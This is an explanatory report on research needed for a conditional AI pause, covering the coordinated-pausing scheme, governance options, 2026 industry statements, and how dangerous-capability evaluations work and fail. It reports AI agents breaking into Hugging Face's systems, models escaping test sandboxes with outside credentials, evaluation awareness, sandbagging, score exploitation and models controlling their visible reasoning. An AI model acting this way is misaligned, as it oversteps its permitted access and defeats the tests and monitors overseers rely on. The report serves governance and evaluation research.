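# Research Questions for a Workable AI Pause: Evaluations, Law, Incident Reporting and Corporate Governance

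## What is a conditional AI pause, and what research does it need?

A conditional AI pause is a temporary stop to work on the most advanced AI models. It starts when a model shows a specified danger and ends when its developer meets a specified safety standard. *Coordinated pausing*, published by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in September 2023, gives the fullest description of the idea. It proposes that all leading developers stop related work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous model.

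Alaga and Schuett, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked what an AI company and its competitors should do if tests found dangerous capabilities in the company's model. Hardly anyone had worked this out. Companies had begun to run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping someone to develop a biological weapon. The evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, an independent non-profit, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2 and had found no sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that leading labs should run such tests, and 93% agreed that labs should pause development if the tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

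The scheme covers only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Under the definition Alaga and Schuett borrow, a frontier model must come close to or exceed the average capability of the most capable existing models, and it must also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition is included because researchers understand novel models less well. Since the definition compares a model with those that already exist, a model that counts as frontier one year may not count the next.

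A conditional pause differs from a moratorium of fixed length. The best-known call for a moratorium was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. According to You On AI's reference entry *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the signatories asked all labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected companies to stop, because competition had become so intense. He thought many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped.

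Alaga and Schuett name the trigger as one of the main differences between their scheme and a moratorium. Under their scheme, work stops only when test results give a reason to stop, and it stops every time they do. This makes the proposal easier to defend to a company that believes its models are safe. It also moves most of the difficulty into the tests, because a conditional pause can work only as well as the evaluation that triggers it, whereas a moratorium can follow set dates.

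Pacing, the third idea in this debate, means limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting development. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals, uses the word in *How to pace the US frontier* to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses it for something milder, in which companies continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm this. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, a government could hold back a whole class of models for a while, and for those models that seems hard to distinguish from a pause.

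### The five steps

Suppose a company tests a partly trained model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks without help. This test is part of evaluation, the first step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The company may run the test alone, hire outsiders or share the task, and one group can write the tests while another runs them.

In step two, individual pausing, the company stops developing and deploying the failed model and any similar ones. It interrupts the current training run, delays scheduled ones and does no fine-tuning (smaller rounds of further training) on the failed model. It also restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and stops publishing related research so that others cannot quickly build something with the same abilities. Alaga and Schuett think, with less certainty, that the company should also stop doing that research. Once a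 company has released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it can no longer restrict access, so participants would have to keep their frontier models behind an online service.

One early reader of the paper asked why development should stop, since a dangerous model seems to harm nobody if it isn't deployed. Alaga and Schuett answer that scaling up a dangerous model would probably make it more dangerous, and that a model can do damage before release if staff use it internally or if someone leaks or steals it. They concede that most risk scenarios require deployment. An incident in July 2026 strengthened their argument. AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own internal testing.

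In step three, coordinated pausing, other developers learn of the finding and apply the same restrictions to their own similar models. The company could tell them directly, announce the result publicly, or inform a third party that passes it on. In step four, investigation, the company isolates the model, guards it against theft, tries to find out why it failed, trains it to be safer, and prepares controls such as a staged release. Outside auditors may help, but rivals probably would not because of confidentiality and competition law.

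Step five is to resume once the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett treat this threshold as the counterpart of the danger threshold that starts the pause, but suggest setting it higher, so that a model must pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the one it failed. They expect that whoever decides will need to use discretion. They do not say where either threshold should lie, or how similar two models must be for a pause triggered by one to cover the other.

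Alaga and Schuett stress that the pause would give time for safety research, especially on a real model with a dangerous ability. Earlier research had often been theoretical or had relied on toy systems. They also describe how the pause could backfire. If developers keep improving their algorithms on small models while large training runs are on hold, the improvements could combine into a sudden jump in capability once the hold lifts. Pausing only deployment would leave this risk in place, which is one more reason they include development. They acknowledge that their arguments rest on plausibility because nobody had tried such a scheme.

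### Four ways to organise it

The same five steps could rely on public pressure, a contract among developers, contracts with one shared auditor, or law. The choice determines who holds power at each step.

| Version | Who tests | Who tells rivals | Who enforces | Who permits resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Developers, by publishing results | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers only | Each developer for itself |
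| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers collectively |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start because it is close to what companies already do, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other three. A developer that tests its own models can run the tests, deliberately or not, in a way that keeps the result below the danger threshold. A pausing agreement adds a binding promise, but a company with a valuable enough model might pay the penalty and continue. An agreement among competitors to stop work may also break competition law. One variation would make a commitment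 to pause a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

Alaga and Schuett place the mutual auditor, one outside body that tests several developers' models, near the best balance between what would be good for society and what might happen. Every model would face the same tests and thresholds, and an outsider has less reason than the developer to ignore a bad result. The weakness is that developers would have to trust an auditor that sometimes relies on its own judgement, when a pause could cost them millions or even billions of dollars. If companies hired different auditors instead, the auditors might not agree on a threshold, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

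Legal requirements would bring the highest compliance, and only this version gives a democratically accountable body a role in the decision. Alaga and Schuett want governments to adopt such requirements eventually, but they caution that legislation is slow, companies may lobby for weak rules, regulators may choose not to enforce the law, and terms like "frontier AI model" are hard to define in a way that lasts.

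### Two lists of open questions

Alaga and Schuett closed with six areas for further research, and a response published online the same year offered seven. Four subjects appear on both lists, which leaves nine distinct questions.

| Question | Alaga and Schuett's six | The response's seven | Step it attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can tests reliably find dangerous capabilities? | Dangerous capability evaluations | Model evaluations | 1 |
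| What result starts a pause, and what ends it? | Safety thresholds | (within model evaluations) | 2 and 5 |
| Which other models and research must stop? | Model similarity | Model similarity and research relevance | 2 and 3 |
| What about models that anyone can download? | – | Open-sourcing regulation | 2 and 3 |
| What does the law permit, and who could sue? | Legal considerations | Legal research | 3, and enforcement throughout |
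| How does news of a finding travel? | – | Incident reporting schemes | 3 |
| Which models exist, and who is using them? | – | Model registers and disclosure requirements | 1 and 3 |
| Who inside the company stops the work? | Internal response policies | Corporate governance | 2, 4 and 5 |
| Why would a developer take part? | Developer buy-in | – | All |

The lists nearly agree on the largest bottlenecks. Alaga and Schuett called the lack of reliable evaluations the most obvious one. In 2023 they knew of ready-to-use tests only for power-seeking behaviour, meaning a model's efforts to gain influence that its developers did not intend. The response treated evaluations as a precondition for everything else but called model similarity probably the largest remaining bottleneck, because without a way to measure similarity, nobody can define what work must stop. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture,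 size, training data and computing power as possible measures, without choosing among them. A narrow measure would let a rival keep working on a model with the same dangerous ability but a different design, while a broad one could mean that a single failed test shuts down most of the industry, which would give companies good reason not to join.

The legal items concern different risks. Alaga and Schuett worried mainly that a coordinated pause might be unlawful, and suggested a narrow safe harbour, a rule protecting defined conduct from liability. The response anticipated that developers would sue whoever imposed a pause, including regulators, and called for studies of comparable disputes in other industries and work on enforceable contracts.

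The three items that appear only in the response are mostly about information. Its author pointed out that companies may supply models to individual clients under confidential deals, without the public or rival developers knowing. The author therefore proposed a register that sorts models by capability, architecture and deployment, with duties to disclose before training and before release. Reporting schemes and whistleblower protection serve the same purpose at step three, because a finding that stays inside one company cannot lead others to pause. The item on open-sourcing is about control, and it follows from the limit on restricting access at step two.

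Internal response policies and corporate governance correspond less closely. Alaga and Schuett meant written protocols that set out in advance what a single developer does after a failed test, and they cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then new, as a start. The concern in the response was that such a protocol might not hold, because staff might continue the research whatever the company's formal position.

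Several of the nine questions cannot be settled without answering others. A register can show which models a pause covers only if someone has decided what makes models similar, and a duty to report dangerous findings needs a threshold for what counts as dangerous.

### Why the questions became urgent in 2026

In 2023 the case for this research rested on capabilities that models might later acquire. By mid-2026 developers were describing a change already under way at their own companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark and published on 4 June 2026, discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Favaro and Clark did not think Anthropic had reached it, but its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. In a recurring test in which Claude must speed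 up the code that trains a small AI model, its average improvement rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold improvement. Favaro and Clark warned against treating the 52-fold result as a real-world training speed-up, and people still chose which problems to work on.

Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and expected that Anthropic would use it if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The means of verification did not yet exist. Fortune (2026) described their essay as urging an industry-wide pause, which is a stronger position. Favaro and Clark added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The first two are Alaga and Schuett's danger and safety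 thresholds, and the third is the choice among their four versions. All three are still open almost three years after Alaga and Schuett's paper.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to pause. They reasoned that society may need the option to buy time, while each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

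Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced systems go wrong. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI was playing a growing part in building its successors, and because he thought a more capable group of agents could have turned the Hugging Face break-in into a catastrophe. In the first step of his three-step plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. In the third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he agreed on the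 need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January 2027 to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its parameters, and would wait longer if the improvements fell short. This delay is close to an individual pause with a safety threshold, although Anthropic chose it without citing a failed test.

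Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objected that the argument about authoritarian states applies to a pause by America or Anthropic alone. He asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that Amodei would not.

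Amodei's own proposals still include something close to a conditional pause. According to Mynavi News's summary, his fifth principle would let authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety standard. A regulator could then impose Alaga and Schuett's second step on one company. The summary includes nothing like their third step, in which one company's finding also stops similar work at its rivals.

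## Can evaluations find dangerous capabilities in time?

The tests for hacking and weapons development that Alaga and Schuett lacked in 2023 now exist, and Anthropic publishes results from them with its major models. Such tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they are much weaker at showing that it lacks one. Under a conditional pause, work continues whenever a model passes, on the assumption that it lacks the capability. Alaga and Schuett thought it crucial to avoid false negatives, meaning dangerous models that don't trigger a pause. They also wanted pauses to be rare, because stopping work is so intrusive.

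### One evaluation from start to finish

The biology tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, illustrate how an evaluation works.

The evaluation begins with a threat scenario. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. A separate, more demanding scenario concerns novel weapons, for which the model would have to replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

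Nobody can safely test the scenario, so evaluators choose tasks that approximate parts of it. For known weapons, Anthropic used two long virology tasks that the model works through on its own, the Virology Capabilities Test (a multiple-choice exam with images), and a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past DNA synthesis companies' screening.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly only because it refuses, so Anthropic took several of these scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The outside experts who tested the model generally used the same version, with web search and research tools.

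Evaluators compare the results with a benchmark of concern. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on the long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the virology exam it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On the DNA test, a model reaches the lowest level of concern if it meets all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 met them for one pathogen.

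Inferring real-world risk from scores is the last step and the least secure. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" the threshold for known weapons, and treated it as if it had. It also plans to retire the DNA test, because a design that passes may not work biologically and the grading may reject some approaches that would. Each score covers one part of the route to a weapon, on a computer, and is weak evidence of whether a person could complete the whole route in a laboratory.

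### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone draws out its best performance. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do when several actions are available, such as whether it breaks rules to finish a task. Safeguard tests measure whether filters and access controls stop people from misusing it.

A single model can get very different results depending on its safeguards. Anthropic releases its strongest models in two forms, Mythos for vetted users and Fable, with stricter safeguards, for everyone. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks such as exploit development. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its filters send cyber requests to that older model. Someone who stole the parameters would have the abilities of Mythos, so a reassuring result for Fable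 cannot replace a capability test of the model without safeguards.

A model's propensity for dangerous behavior can fall without a fall in its capability. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is better at hacking than its predecessors, so the drop presumably reflects a change in propensity. Whether it would behave the same way outside a test is a separate question.

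### How many failures are enough?

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators run a task repeatedly. Suppose a model has an independent 1% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt. An evaluator who made 100 attempts would have about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no successes.

To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs to see 299 failures in a row. A model with a 1% success rate would fail that many times in a row just under 5% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. Dividing three by the number of consecutive failures gives roughly the highest success rate still compatible with them at 95% confidence.

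| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 100 attempts all fail | Failures in a row needed to put the rate lower, with 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.01% | 29 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 37% | 299 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 | 63% |

A model with a low success rate is more useful to attackers who can check each attempt quickly. A hacker often learns at once whether an attempt worked and can try again, so a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may be useful. The same model is much less useful to someone who needs weeks in a laboratory to check each attempt.

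The calculation is also optimistic, because it accounts only for failures due to chance. If the prompt is poor or the model lacks a tool it needs, all 300 attempts may fail for the same reason, and the model may succeed at once with a better set-up. Success is much easier to interpret, because one genuine success shows that the model can do the task, provided the grading is sound. In the DNA test, Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for its one pathogen only once, so with a little less luck Anthropic would have recorded zero out of ten.

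### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that is the best public evidence on how test scores relate to real-world risk. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA.

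The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, without protocols or coaching. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with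 a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

This result is only partly reassuring. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit to novices unlikely, at least for models of mid-2025, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the models they used are now well over a year old.

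The trial still gives a strong reason not to infer danger directly from a benchmark score. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic also uses. But the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. As one explanation, the researchers suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

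Anthropic's work with experts fits this explanation. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found order-of-magnitude errors and dose figures that were guesses, and Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Among the chemistry experts, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it zero.

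By November models were giving more substantial help, at least with written plans. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a 16-hour planning exercise with Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Because the exercise ended with written plans, it cannot show whether Mythos 5.2 would have changed the result in Hong and colleagues' laboratory.

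### Cybersecurity

Evidence about hacking is easier to obtain because evaluators can use real software and often check automatically whether an attack worked. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%. The models' training data may have described some of these flaws, so these figures could overstate their ability to find new ones.

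Work on current software doesn't have that weakness. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities in Firefox. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Both accounts come from partners Anthropic chose to quote, though confirmed bugs are hard to dispute.

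Comparing models is harder. Some sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on a range of cyber benchmarks. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to begin a project costing more than $100 million to secure important software. The scores alone cannot settle whether the benchmarks missed a real difference between the models or the two releases called for similar caution.

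The July break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence that AI agents can attack a defended network than any benchmark result. But a real break-in is a very bad way to discover that capability. The agents came from OpenAI's internal testing, so an evaluation of dangerous capabilities needs secure containment as well as good tasks.

### Autonomy

Autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without help, matters for scenarios in which a model automates AI research or operates outside human control. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa and colleagues developed the measure at METR, an independent non-profit that began as the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team.

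METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models of 2025, it was around 110 minutes. The 50% threshold is a convention, and someone who can easily retry may benefit from using a model on much longer tasks, where it succeeds only occasionally.

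METR has used this measure to argue that particular models were too weak to be dangerous. It estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The result fit the existing trend, and METR knew of no change in the model's design or training that would greatly alter the risk. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors in terms of automating AI research and spreading copies of itself outside human control.

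This kind of argument needs a clear gap between what the model can do and what serious harm would require. The gap soon became hard to measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that in March 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR (2026) also estimated that correcting errors in how long tasks take people might cut the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

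In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026).

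Agents also perform much worse in real research than a week-long horizon might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed research acceleration more directly, using internal company evidence, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

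### Sources of error and their remedies

A capable model can look harmless if evaluators elicit its abilities poorly. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with specialised software around it and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, though ARC-AGI-3 is a puzzle benchmark that doesn't test dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can remove safeguards, supply better tools and have skilled people write the prompts. These steps help a great deal, but evaluators can't be sure they have found the best set-up. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic does not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

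Benchmarks become less useful when models reach the top of the scale, because a perfect score shows that a capability is present but not how far it extends. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, up from its predecessor's 78.5%.

Anthropic's test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run political influence campaigns is a more awkward case. Without its safeguards, the model scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test no longer seemed informative and used simulated people as targets. That may well be right, but a strict rule that work stops after a failed test would have applied here, and the developer itself decided that the test no longer counted.

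When models outgrow a set of tests, writing harder ones helps only briefly. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By March, Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the new collection could measure. Long tasks are expensive to write and to time. AI models have failed to design useful evaluations for METR, so people must still do most of this work, while the models they test improve every few months.

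Test results also lose their meaning if a developer trains on the test. The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models had time horizons of one to four hours, only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range, and their topics were public. A company could have raised its score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. On tests for dangerous capabilities, developers are instead tempted to train a model to fail the known tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

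In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend protecting audit criteria against such gaming. Evaluators can keep tasks secret and replace them regularly, but then outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are any good. Models can also cheat during a test, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning that caught many such cases.

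Better tools can make an evaluation result out of date. The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the gain in real-world ability between April and December 2025 came from the software around models, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rather than from the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would stop people from relying on old results, although someone would still have to notice the change and pay for a new test.

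The hardest problem is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic has a judge model score transcripts of its behavioural tests after an investigation of the tested model's internal activity. A high score means the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 received a high score, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

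In a propensity test, a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so the fall in sandbox escapes from 39% to 3.1% could partly reflect this recognition. In a capability test, a model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but gave little indication of how much this changed its behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

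One way to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming on tests is to read its reasoning. In its GPT-5 assessment, METR combined an AI review of the reasoning with a checklist of questions for OpenAI, and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. This method depends on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing. That assumption is getting weaker, because Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic also examines models' internal activity, monitors models during training and internal use, and invites outside testers. For Mythos 5.2, these included METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to Help Net Security. These methods make it harder for a model to hide something, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists the possibility that models recognize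 tests more often than the company believes.

### Fast tests and slow tests

For a pause to prevent harm, a test result must arrive before anyone can misuse the model, and preferably before training ends. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training but makes its final determination on the version it intends to release. Automated tests are quick enough to run during training, but they stop being useful sooner than other tests and are the weakest evidence of what people can do in the real world.

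Trials with people are more informative but slow. During the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, and the results appeared about six months after the trial ended. Anthropic ran two trials of this kind for Mythos Preview, according to its April system card, but it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. Skipping them saves effort but risks missing a model that crosses a threshold with only a small improvement.

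Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 probably cannot replace the experts needed for a novel weapon. He is less confident about later models. Each release improves modestly on the last, and he expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that still limit them. He is not convinced that current methods would reveal this in advance.

Since tests cannot prove that a capability is absent, evaluators have relied on showing that a model is far too weak to be dangerous. That was reasonable for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When a model nears the threshold, the cautious alternative is to assume that it has the capability. Anthropic already does this for known biological weapons. It applies the matching safeguards and accepts that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed the threshold.

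## What result should start a pause, and what should end it?

A danger threshold is the finding that starts a pause, and a safety threshold is the evidence a developer must produce before it may resume. Alaga and Schuett wanted pauses to be rare but also to catch every dangerous model, and they called how to balance these aims an open question. They thought a pause might be appropriate only where remedies after the harm would not be enough.

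They say little about why the safety threshold should be the higher of the two. One reason is that a developer knows which test its model failed and can train the model until it passes, so a later pass on the same test is weak evidence that the danger has gone.

### Four things a trigger could measure

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to apply because the developer knows the figure in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. Both laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, which is probably its best use. Compute is a poor guide to danger because better algorithms can get more capability from the same hardware. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic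 using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, so a compute trigger would probably have missed it.

A capability trigger is closer to the harm, but any error in the evaluation behind it carries over. Once one model crosses the trigger, later models presumably will too. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known biological weapons, so if work stops every time a model fails, a trigger at that level would also stop every successor, unless good safeguards count as a way to pass.

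An estimate of risk accounts for safeguards, how a model tends to behave, who can use it and how well the company secures it. A pause should reduce risk, but nobody can measure risk directly, and the developer makes most of the judgements that go into the estimate.

The rate of progress also matters because a fast-improving model may be harmless today but leave testers less time before a more capable one arrives. Triggers based on rate and risk can also give different results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rate trigger might therefore have stopped work that a risk trigger would have allowed.

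### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose 5% of frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about 32%, would be dangerous, so if every flag started a pause, about two pauses in three would be needless. A pass is more reliable, because only 5 of the 860 models that pass, or 0.6%, would be dangerous.

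Whether a 32% chance of danger justifies a pause depends on how much harm the pause would do and how much it would prevent. Let C be the harm done by a needless pause, and H the harm prevented by a justified pause minus the harm that pause does. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, pausing is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is when p exceeds C ÷ (C + H). At 32%, a pause is worthwhile if H is more than about twice C. If H is 20 times C, the threshold falls to 4.8%, and even an untested model, with its 5% chance of being dangerous, is just above it. Developers would then have to pass a test before continuing.

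The same reasoning determines how sensitive the test should be. Suppose evaluators lower the score that triggers a pause, so that the test catches 98% of dangerous models but flags 30% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, missed dangers fall from 5 to 1, while needless pauses rise from 95 to 285. Accepting 190 extra pauses to avoid four missed dangers makes sense only if a missed danger does more than 47.5 times as much harm as a needless pause. Someone who fears a pandemic will readily accept that, but someone who thinks the likely harm is a run of costly cyberattacks may not, and better tests would not settle their disagreement.

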